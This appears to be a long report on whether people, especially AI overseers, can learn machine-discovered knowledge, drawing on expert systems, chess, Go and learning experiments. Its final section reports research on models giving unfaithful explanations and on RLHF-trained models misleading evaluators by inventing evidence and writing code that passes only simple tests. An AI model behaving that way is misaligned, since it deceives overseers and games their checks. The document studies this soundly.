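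A similar problem at a steelworks shows why overseers need to understand the system they oversee. In the 1970s, Hoogovens used a computer to control the rollers that flatten hot steel, and kept human operators on to take over if it malfunctioned. According to van Emden and Vellino, who are retelling a magazine report, the operators couldn't make sense of what the line was doing, so they couldn't tell when to override the computer. At first they wanted to step in when it was working properly. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have.

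### From a table of heart rhythms to rules

KARDIO, a 1980s expert system, applied the same ideas to medicine. It diagnosed heart rhythm disorders from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Textbooks described individual disorders but didn't systematically describe what an ECG looks like when a patient has several at once, and the effects of single disorders don't combine in any simple way.

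KARDIO's builders therefore wrote a simulation of the heart's electrical system and ran it on every plausible combination. This produced a table of more than 5 megabytes, with 140,966 pairs that each matched one of 2,419 single or combined rhythm disorders to an ECG pattern. The table followed from what doctors knew about the parts of the heart, but much of the knowledge in it had never been written down.

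Mozetič's *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO* compares four forms of this knowledge on a smaller version of the problem, with 943 disorders.

| Form of the knowledge | Size | Average time to diagnose one ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 15 KB | 50.35 seconds |
| Simulation with four levels of detail | 45 KB | 2.67 seconds |
| Complete table | 750 KB | 0.22 seconds |
| Compressed rules | 25 KB | 0.55 seconds |

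The simulation is small but slow, because it has to try all 943 disorders to see which would produce the ECG. Looking up the answer in the table is fast, but the table takes 50 times as much space as the simulation. A learning program produced the rules by searching for the shortest conditions that still tell the entries apart. The rules take up a thirtieth of the table's space and are nearly as fast.

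In plain words, one of the rules runs:

*If the main spike of the ECG has its normal shape, then no regular rhythm is starting in the heart's lower chambers, the signal is travelling normally through the branches that lead there, and the patient does not have Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome.*

The syndrome involves an extra electrical path between the upper and lower chambers. A cardiologist could learn this rule easily. But each rule deals with only one of ten features of the ECG, so making a diagnosis means finding the disorders that satisfy up to ten sets of conditions. A computer does this in half a second, while a doctor would have to keep track of several lists of exceptions at once.

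Mozetič concludes that some of the rules have a clear medical meaning but many are "too complex to be easy to understand", and that the simulation offers better explanations. The experiment measured storage and time, and did not directly measure how much doctors would learn from any of the four. It shows that the form that suits a computer best may lie outside the human window.

### Strategies from an endgame table

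Ivan Bratko, one of KARDIO's builders, later worked with Matej Guid, Martin Možina and Aleksander Sadikov on making such knowledge teachable. Their paper *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* covers the endgame of king, bishop and knight against king. White can nearly always force checkmate within 33 moves, but the method is notoriously hard to learn.

They looked for goals instead of moves. A rule might give White the goal of confining the black king to a smaller area in positions with certain features. The player then looks a few moves ahead for a way to do it. The learning program proposed rules, and when one failed, it presented the position to a chess expert, who explained it in ordinary chess terms. The program then had to build that explanation into its next attempt. This kept the rules close to ideas that players already used. The result was an ordered list of goals,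 and the player pursues the best one currently within reach.

A player who follows the goals may need more moves than one who follows the table, but can win without remembering the table. This tradeoff is worthwhile in an endgame where any checkmate wins. A simpler rule might be a bad choice in medicine if it works badly for the patients in most danger.

Chess teachers who reviewed the instructions thought them suitable for teaching, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how well people learn from them. The method also relied on an expert who had the right concepts for explaining each failure. Nobody could supply those concepts for an endgame beyond human understanding, such as those that defeated Michie's grandmasters. Even the two-bishops endgame, which Roycroft partly mastered, would have been very hard for such an expert.

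### When an explanation makes people worse

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether people learn more from a machine's rule than from the examples alone, as Michie's standard requires. Participants couldn't learn a certain relation from examples, but they applied it correctly when given a definition from Metagol, a program that learns logical rules. Overseers would benefit most from ideas like this one, which are hard to discover but easy to use. In another experiment, people understood a program less well when it used meaningless names for the relations it had invented.

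A correct rule doesn't always help people. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports on teaching people to play two simple games. Some of the rules they were given helped them play significantly better than people who had learned by themselves, but other rules made people play significantly worse than if they had received no help. The harmful rules were correct, and a computer could have used them without difficulty.

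Ai and colleagues explain the difference with a "cognitive window", a more precise relative of Michie's idea. It sets two limits:

- **Learning the rule.** The number of possible rules that could be built from the same ingredients must not be too large for a person to search. People apparently have to reconstruct a rule for themselves even when someone shows it to them.
- **Using the rule.** The rule must contain shortcuts that make it less work to carry out than solving the problem without it.

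Noughts and crosses is a convenient illustration of the second limit. Suppose you are playing crosses, it is your third turn, and neither player can complete a line straight away. Here are two rules for finding a winning move:

*Choose a square that lets you complete a line next turn, whatever your opponent does.*

*Choose a square that gives you two lines that each need one more cross.*

Both rules pick out the same moves in such a position. With the first, you may have to imagine a cross in each of the five empty squares and then each of your opponent's four replies, which makes 20 combinations, while the second only requires you to count your own lines. The difference hardly matters for a computer, but a beginner might get lost halfway through the combinations and do worse than a friend who had just been playing for fun.

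A few well-chosen examples may be enough to identify a rule, which learning theorists describe as a small teaching dimension. The rule may still be exhausting to apply.

The games were simple and the participants had little time, so the limits would probably be less strict for a specialist who could study for months. But the result shows that an unhelpful explanation can do more harm than wasting the reader's time. Before a hospital gives its doctors the model's rule about bleeding, it should check that doctors who study the rule judge new cases better than doctors who have seen only the patients' records.

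### Making proofs shorter

Theoretical computer scientists now have to rewrite proofs that models have produced. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Well-known methods take about n² steps, and many other results assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which proves that the exponent can be lowered to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

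For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent reduces n² by only about 1%, and any extra overhead could easily cancel that gain. The proof is therefore valuable mainly for the idea behind it, so rewriting it clearly is especially important. Alman and Vassilevska Williams strengthened the result, which is better evidence that they understood it than a tidy summary would be, because improving a proof requires knowing which of its steps can be tightened. But they are experts in this kind of problem, and a graduate student might need much more help, even with the simplified version.

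*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes measuring such improvements by a proof's length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Anything already in the library adds nothing to the length, and an argument that appears several times needs to be written out only once.

Suppose a proof repeats the same 12-line argument five times, taking 60 lines. If the author states the argument once as a lemma and cites it in one line each time, the total falls to 12 + 5 = 17 lines. If the lemma is already in the library, only the 5 citations remain. Letovsky also cites Aksenov and colleagues, who argued in March 2026 that the theorems mathematicians find interesting are a tiny minority of all possible theorems and stand out because they make so much else shorter.

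A computer can calculate this measure, so a model could search through equivalent versions of its own proof and keep the shortest without waiting for a human reader. Proofs that lack useful definitions are probably harder to follow, and a measure of length would penalise them.

However, a reader who doesn't know the lemma has to learn its 12 lines, so for that reader the proof is still 17 lines long. Lean's library contains far more mathematics than any one person knows. A fairer measure would take as given only the definitions a particular reader has already mastered, so its result would differ between Vassilevska Williams and her students.

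A text can also be short because it leaves out what a learner needs. MYCIN's tetracycline rule is about as short as a rule can be, and Clancey had to expand it before anyone could learn much from it. The edition of Anthropic's rewritten Riemann proof meant for reading is about four times as long as the compact one. Letovsky concedes that a comprehensible proof and an insightful one may not be the same thing.

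### New words for new ideas

A good definition often needs a name. Doctors use the term "compromised host" for anyone whose defences against infection are weak, whether from steroids, pregnancy or a low white cell count. Clancey calls it a label for a poorly understood pattern of causes, but it is useful because a student who has learned it can make sense of many separate rules at once.

Hewitt and colleagues argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will need many more such words. Some would name human ideas that people want to teach to a model, and others would name a model's ideas that people want to learn. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. The user who typed "adjacent" for Muggleton's CIGOL program could borrow a word from English, but somebody would have to invent one for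 an idea that only a machine has.

Hewitt and colleagues gave a language model a new word and trained only the model's internal representation of that word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both experiments taught a human idea to a machine. Overseers need to learn ideas from the model instead, and no one can directly adjust a person's representation of a word.

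A new word is also risky, because people can use it fluently without knowing what it covers. If the researchers named the model's blood-test pattern "silent thinning", doctors might soon be using the term with slightly different meanings. To learn what it covers, they would need to see patients who have the pattern, patients who nearly have it, and patients whose blood looks similar for another reason.

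### Who can tell what is hard

Having the model rewrite its own knowledge for people would save effort. To do this well, the model would have to predict which parts they will find difficult. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* reports a test of this ability. Li and colleagues asked more than 20 language models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics, then compared the estimates with real students' results.

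They scored the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On average the models scored below 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, and even the combined estimates of 14 models reached only about 0.66. The models also tended to rate questions as easier than students found them. On the US medical licensing exam, most of the models correctly answered the questions that people most often got wrong.

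Telling the models to answer as a weak, average or strong student hardly helped. It typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, because they kept giving correct answers to questions a weak student would have got wrong.

OpenAI and other companies have since released much stronger models, and some may be better at this. But the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 suggests that greater ability alone doesn't guarantee improvement. A model could rate the step about recent infections as too obvious to mention, even though the doctor may need that step to follow the explanation.

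Li and colleagues suggest training models on records of the mistakes that students make. Exam boards have plenty of these records for algebra and anatomy. None exist for knowledge that only a model has, because nobody has tried to learn it yet. The first records will have to come from the first few doctors who study the new rule, so whoever teaches them should write down every mistake they make.

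## Testing whether people learned what the machine discovered

The first doctors to study the rule about blood thinners may well find it convincing, but finding out whether they have learned to use it requires testing them on new patients without the model. Few researchers have run this kind of test on knowledge that came from a machine, and most of those few used games.

### What a sound test needs

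A hospital could test its doctors in five steps:

1. All the doctors judge the records of some past patients, which gives each doctor a starting score.
2. Half the doctors, picked at random, study the model's rule.
3. The other half spend the same time on the same examples without seeing the rule.
4. Both groups judge new patients without the model's help.
5. Both groups judge another set of new patients a few months later.

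It is tempting to leave out the comparison group, since that means giving half the doctors a worse lesson. But doctors who practise on real cases tend to improve whether or not the rule is any good, so the hospital has to subtract:

effect of the rule = taught group's gain − comparison group's gain

If doctors taught the rule improve from 50% to 70% correct, and the other doctors improve from 50% to 62%, the rule added 8 points, not 20. Michie's ultra-strong standard requires the same comparison.

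The later test matters because a good score right after the lesson doesn't guarantee that the skill will last. The skills of the Army's mine-detector operators faded after a month without practice.

The hospital would also do better to grade the doctors' answers against what happened to the patients than against the model's advice. If it used the advice, a doctor who had only learned to imitate the model would get full marks for copying its mistakes. Some of the new patients should be people to whom the rule doesn't apply, because otherwise a doctor who applied it to everybody would look like an expert.

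### An endgame specialist against a perfect table

In 1980 Kopec and Niblett tested the endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft's claim to have mastered king and rook against king and knight. They checked his play against a complete table of the ending, and every move was perfect. For the next project Roycroft chose two bishops against knight, which he considered too complex for an unaided specialist to master thoroughly, and he partly mastered it.

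Roycroft describes the project in *Expert Against Oracle*, a paper that Michie and Hayes-Michie attach to their report. He had studied endgames all his life and edited EG, a magazine about them, but he called himself a strong player, not a master. He played against Ken Thompson's database for the two-bishops ending, which covers about 250 million positions by Roycroft's count. The database could show him all the best moves in any legal position, but not why they were best.

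Roycroft began in October 1984 by studying the ending with every aid he could find except the database, though he did use 12 lines of perfect play that someone had already taken from it. He then played ten games against the database and won eight. The shortest possible wins added up to only 38% of the moves he played. At that rate, a win that should have taken 50 moves would have taken him about 132.

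He then had unlimited access to the database, and tried again. This time he won seven games and abandoned two, and an operating error spoiled the other. The shortest possible wins now came to 51.4% of the moves he played. At that rate, the 50-move win would take him about 97 moves instead of 132.

He won 80% of his games before he had free access to the database and 78% after, excluding the spoiled game, so the access did not make him more likely to win. It did apparently make him more efficient. Efficiency is probably the better guide to what he had learned, because that figure draws on hundreds of moves and the win count on only ten results.

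The scoring is the best part of this experiment, because Roycroft measured himself against a database that plays perfectly rather than against another player's opinion. But he was the only person tested, and there was no comparison group. Ten long games are good practice, so he might have played the next ten more efficiently even without more help from the database. His starting score was also not quite a true baseline, because he had already seen the 12 lines.

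Roycroft couldn't learn from the database as he would from a teacher, so he had to invent the concepts himself. His 1983 description of a longest possible win, which he divided into five phases, contains two good examples of these concepts.

One is restraint, where White's king or one of the bishops is hemmed in at the start of such a win, and White may need a dozen moves to release it. For instance, if a bishop is trapped in the corner on h1, the king has to walk to f1 or h3. A player who knows to look for the trapped piece has a purpose for all those moves.

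The other concerns the defensive set-up that the textbooks had thought safe, in which Black's knight stands diagonally next to a corner with the king beside it. White can drive the king out, but Black may be able to set up the same defence in another corner. Roycroft knew of only four positions in which White drives the king out and Black can never rebuild the defence. White can therefore spend this phase, which lasts about eight moves, aiming for one of those four positions.

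His description is much less definite about the next phase, which lasts more than 20 moves and is in no textbook. He writes of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could tell that Black was hoping to rebuild the defence, but he gives White no goal as clear as the four targets. White's aims in this phase were presumably among the things he did not learn from the table.

### Thirteen experts and a 71-move win

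Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that Roycroft could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". They moved on to queen against two bishops, which they thought even less accessible to people. They sent thirteen experts a 71-move win, with Roycroft's five phases as a model. They describe all thirteen as grandmasters, although their own list gives only four that title. Ten did not reply. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the complexity had awed these ten, but they may just have been busy.

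The three experts, who replied anonymously, disagreed about what happens in the game. One found no distinct phases and listed a few recurring features, such as sudden long queen moves to control important squares. Another divided the win into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves and compared it to sheep-herding, with the queen as the dog and the king as the shepherd looking on. The third wrote a much longer analysis and put the breaks at about moves 5, 24 and 60, none of which matches the second expert's.

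The third expert also wondered whether such phases are "really there" or whether people invent them when they explain the computer's play to others. Every manoeuvre in this expert's notes was already familiar. The expert added that the computer might have used some new ones, but that everyone could have missed them because they were new. Schut and colleagues raised the same problem nearly forty years later about people who study AlphaZero's games.

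The third expert most valued learning from the table that White can win this ending unless Black reaches one particular fortress. Players who would once have agreed to a draw now had a reason to play on, even if they had learned nothing about how to win. Nobody tested whether any of the three descriptions would help a player, so this follow-up shows how hard it is to put such a game into words but leaves open whether people can learn from it.

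### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, filtered them, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them. All four were current or former holders of world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all. The players first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after. The players never saw a label or an explanation of any concept.

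| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 journal article. The 2023 version by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The article has one puzzle fewer but still lists a gain of 6 points, which fits the older figure, when its own counts give a gain of 9 points. This is a small error. Altogether, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

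With so few puzzles, luck could explain much of the improvement. Someone with a 40% chance of solving each puzzle would typically solve two or three more or fewer in a second set of 12 without learning anything. The second and third grandmasters' gains were that size. All four players improved, which is more impressive because it would happen only one time in 16 if each were equally likely to go up or down.

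Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. For eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times. That is still fairly good evidence of an improvement, but the same four people produced all 13 results, so even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence.

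An example shows what the players may have learned. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a terrible trade, and goes on developing pieces. The trade works because the pawn move has weakened the black king's position, and White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

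In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn beside White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, but afterwards explained several purposes of the queen move and called the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the puzzles' common idea as using small tactical threats for long-term ends. They admit that this description may not capture it, so the player may have learned a concept that nobody involved could define.

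Another possible explanation is that the grandmasters learned to expect strange moves. After studying a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, a player might start looking for unnatural ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that players at this level routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. That may be true, but a comparison group would have been more persuasive. The researchers had used one with their AI student, and could in principle have shown a second group of players AlphaZero's solutions to random positions.

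The scoring makes this objection harder to dismiss, because a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A grandmaster would have received no credit for a different move that was just as good, but full credit for guessing AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. The players wrote down their thinking, but Schut and colleagues have not released the individual solutions, to protect the players' privacy, so others can't check how good the "wrong" answers were. Schut and colleagues also did not test the players again later. They call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

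### A strategy that outlived its teachers

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a much larger experiment with a comparison group. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on a network of 12 nodes joined by links. A player makes ten moves, and each link adds between −50 and 400 points to the score. The player sees only the links leading out of nodes already visited.

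A cautious player can keep taking links worth 200. The links worth 400 lie further in, and to reach them the player must first accept three losses. The best possible scores are:

cautious: 10 × 200 = 2,000

accepting losses: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People rarely found the better strategy because they avoided links that lost them points. The odds that a person's route included three losses were about 30% of the odds for a route picked at random. A simple learning program, which had no such bias against losses, practised on 1,000 networks for about five minutes. It first settled on the cautious strategy and then discovered the better one.

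Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, while the other half contained only people. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one as a teacher, without knowing which of them were machines. The learner watched the teacher's moves on a network, copied them and then tried the same network alone. After four rounds of this, the learner solved four new networks without help, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. No player met the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

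One of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, the strategy spread at once, and 90 per cent of the first learners picked a machine as their teacher. People were still using the strategy in the last generation, four steps away from the machines, in 9 of the 15 mixed populations, but it died out earlier in the other six.

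This is the clearest evidence that a machine's discovery caused people to do better, because there was a comparison group. People in both kinds of population had the same practice and the same kind of lesson, and the populations differed mainly in what the first generation could teach. Between 30% and 50% of the later players in the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing, although they knew that nobody would pass their notes on, while hardly anyone in the human-only populations described it.

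The figure of 9 out of 15 is less impressive than it may sound, because Brinkmann and colleagues classified each population by its best players. A strategy could "survive" in a group where most people had not learned it. The mixed populations' advantage also shrank, from about 405 points among the players who learned directly from the first generation to about 229 points in the last generation, where the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 407.

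The players also didn't have to learn when the strategy fails. Brinkmann and colleagues removed the networks, about 9% of the total, in which always taking the highest immediate reward beats always going for losses. So a player who had learned "always take the loss first" would never have done worse because of the mistake, whereas an overseer who applied such a simple rule in real work probably would.

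### Three conditions for survival

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy can change how people solve problems only if people wouldn't find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it is better than what they already do.

They explored these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 artificial agents, some of them machines in the early generations. The "human" agents have ten tries each, and only about 1% of their tries are attempts at the better strategy. The machines have at least 1,000 tries each and can divide them evenly between the two strategies. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a human agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering the better strategy, and a machine with 1,000 tries has about a 39% chance. But the discovery disappears if the agents often fail to learn it from each other, or if rewards are so noisy that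 they can't tell who is doing well.

Few strategies may meet all three conditions. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people discovered the simple strategies without any machine, while strategies that needed a long and exact sequence of moves were too hard for them to learn and pass on. Because the final game was designed to fall between these extremes, the experiment shows that people can learn and pass on a machine's discovery, but not how often they will.

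Roycroft's ending seems to fail the second condition, at least in its fourth phase. The rule about blood thinners might fail the third. Players in the experiment could see everyone's scores and mostly copied the best, but a doctor who follows the rule may wait years to find out whether it prevented a bleed or caused a stroke, so colleagues would have little reason to copy it. A small group can also lose a strategy by chance if only a few people know it. A hospital with two doctors who understand the rule could lose it when one retires and the other changes jobs.

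### Planning with a model, then working alone

The machines in the network game taught by example, but language models can also explain. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models that solve problems best are also the best at getting ideas across. Each of 118 people first worked with a language model on ideas for solving a problem, then had to carry out the solution alone. Someone who had agreed to the model's plan without understanding it would get stuck when working alone.

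People who had worked with models that scored higher on benchmarks generally got better results, but the relationship was inconsistent, with significant outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers have to work on directly. Consistent with this, GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at estimating which exam questions students would find hard. A hospital choosing a model to teach its doctors should therefore try several and compare what the doctors can do afterwards, instead of relying on benchmark rankings.

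The second phase did test people without help, but the test was fairly lenient because they carried out a solution they had just helped plan, and could succeed by understanding only that solution. Someone who had learned something more general should also be able to solve a second problem that needs the same idea in a different form. The experiment was also about how well models explain their reasoning in general, which is broader than whether they can convey something no person knew.

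### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years, and they leave a record of every move. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move that KataGo would have played:

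quality = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%. A different move that is just as good scores 100%, which makes this a fairer measure than the one in the grandmaster study. The same measure could be used in that study if the players' answers were public.

The quality of professional play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs were released in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if the game's sequence of moves up to and including it had never occurred before in their records. Before 2016, novel moves were on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards,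 other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

The players could have achieved some of this by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in places where memory should not help:

- **Moves that differ from KataGo's.** About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% improved too.
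- **Moves later in the opening.** By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- **Replies to a surprise.** If an opponent departs from the program's line, a memorised continuation is no longer available. The replies to such departures improved as well.

They also checked whether players had copied the novel moves from programs. They added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the records, dated just before 2016, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

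These checks make it very unlikely that players had only memorised whole games, but they are weaker at ruling out memorised parts of games. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board and can play them in a game that is new as a whole. A professional who has memorised a program's corner sequences and the right answers to the usual mistakes could do better in all three checks without much better judgement. A player could also have memorised a good move from a program that disagrees with KataGo.

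*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) offers another reason for caution. It compares players' moves with a program's and finds that the gap narrowed over the first 50 moves, but not clearly between moves 51 and 140. Better general judgement should also help in the middle game, although fights there depend heavily on calculation, and no amount of study will let a person calculate like a computer. Professionals most likely learned a good deal about judging the early board, some of it as memorised sequences, and much less about the rest of the game.

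According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, players improved little after AlphaGo's debut and much more once they had open-source programs and tools for analysing games with them. Watching a superhuman player was apparently not enough. With a program at home, players could try the move that seemed natural and find out what was wrong with it. Part of the delay may simply have been the time learning takes. But the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could not try out their own moves against it, and Schut and colleagues suggest adding this to future experiments.

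The Go records can't rule out all causes other than AI, because nobody assigned some professionals to study with AI and others to study without it. But the sudden rise after such a long flat stretch makes AI by far the most plausible cause. The records cover years, which is longer than any of the experiments. They can't show how long the knowledge would last without the programs, because the players never stopped studying with them.

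### What a better experiment would look like

The table compares the studies on the main parts of the test.

| Study | Who learned | Starting score | Test without help | Comparison group | Test after a delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roycroft, in Michie and Hayes-Michie | 1 endgame specialist | Yes, after seeing 12 perfect lines | Ten games against the database | None | None | Efficiency rose from 38% to 51.4%; wins fell from 8 to 7 |
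| Schut and colleagues | 4 grandmasters | Yes | New puzzles | None | None | From 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51 |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 1,155 people online | Two practice networks for each learner | New networks | 15 human-only populations | None for individuals | Strategy lasted in 9 of 15 mixed populations |
| Shi and colleagues | 118 people | Not part of the two phases | Solutions planned with a model | Between models | None | Benchmark rank was an unreliable guide |
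| Shin and colleagues | Professional Go players | 66 years of earlier games | Mostly new positions | None | Years of games, with continued study | Quality rose sharply after 2016 |

The experiment with the best comparison group taught a rule that fits in one sentence, and the experiments on difficult knowledge tested five people in total. Testing difficult knowledge on a larger group is feasible, at least in chess. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters. AlphaZero is not public, but Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design, still competes at the highest level of computer chess and could evaluate the quality of the players' answers, as KataGo did in Go.

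The researchers would randomly divide strong players into two groups. One group would study AlphaZero's solutions to the concept puzzles. The other would spend the same amount of time studying Lc0's solutions to difficult positions unrelated to those concepts. Both groups would come to expect strange moves, so any advantage for the first group would have to come from the concepts. Everyone would then solve new puzzles, and another set three months later.

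The number of players needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose each player tries 12 puzzles before the lesson and 12 after it, with about a 40% chance of solving each. The researchers would need roughly 16 players in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point advantage over the comparison group. The grandmasters gained about 22 points, but some of that may have come from practice or from expecting strange moves. If the concepts themselves added only 10 points, each group would need more than 60 players.

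There are too few world champions for a study of that size, so most of the players would have to be weaker. Schut and colleagues chose the very best players because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn what lies beyond it, at least from puzzles alone. If ordinary masters learned nothing, the researchers would not know whether the concepts were unteachable or the players were not yet ready for them. They could find out by giving some of the masters a longer course, with explanations and a program to practise against, and testing them again.

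## When the teacher is the model being overseen

Roycroft could trust the endgame database he learned from. It held the results of an exhaustive calculation, with no explanations of the moves, so any misleading idea he took from it was his own. A language model, however, can teach a doctor something false, which the doctor may then use to judge the same model's advice.

This can happen in three ways. The model's rule about blood thinners may be wrong. The rule may be right, but the model may explain it with reasons that have nothing to do with how it reaches its advice. Or training may have rewarded the model for convincing people, which would make its lessons persuasive whether or not they are true.

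### Lessons that contain mistakes

Beginners rarely notice when a chatbot teaches them something false. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, had 177 people learn introductory statistics with a chatbot they had programmed to make certain factual errors. The learners could consult an online textbook and search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025) reports that they still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not.

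Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already believed. This doesn't work well for beginners, and everyone is a beginner when only a model has the relevant knowledge.

Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) looked at AI feedback on statistics exams. On a question about owning dogs or cats, the model invented birds and fishes, which a student would probably notice. In eight other cases, it confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, with one whose categories have no order. A student could easily believe that and carry the mistake into later work.

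Learners do better when they can tell that something is wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave three groups feedback on twelve maths problems, with errors in none, half or all of it. A fourth group got no feedback. People improved significantly when the feedback was always accurate and, surprisingly, when it always contained errors, but the researchers report no such gain when half of it did. They suggest that people whose feedback was always faulty noticed the errors and spent longer thinking about the problems. The tests before and after used identical questions, so this is weak evidence of lasting learning. Still, it suggests that a teacher who is usually right may be harder to guard against than one who is always wrong.

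### Right answers with the wrong reasons

The experiments with planted hints found that a model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced its answer. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn when an AI's answers are right but its reasons are wrong. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings from photographs. The AI's answers were always correct, but one group saw explanations that pointed to visible features that did not fit the style. Everyone then took a test without help and described the styles in their own words.

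| Help during practice | Test without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answers and correct explanations | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers and wrong explanations | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task, but their evidence for this is weak. The gap between 72.5% and 63.3% was not statistically significant, and people who had seen wrong explanations still improved by about 11 percentage points during the study. The evidence is clearer that these people described the styles worse than people who had seen only the answers.

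A doctor could pass an ordinary test after learning the wrong reasons. Suppose the model responds to a low platelet count, but its explanation cites the patient's age. If most practice patients with low platelets are old, a doctor who has learned to look at age will do well. The mistake will show only with a young patient who has low platelets or an old one who has a normal count.

### Training on human approval

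Companies commonly train language models on human approval. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve a wrong answer because it sounds right, the training rewards answers that sound right, even when they are wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment in which training a model on approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and ten minutes to judge each computer program. The training barely changed how often the model was right, but in one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by about 18 percentage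 points. The trained model cherry-picked evidence from the stories or invented it, and it wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

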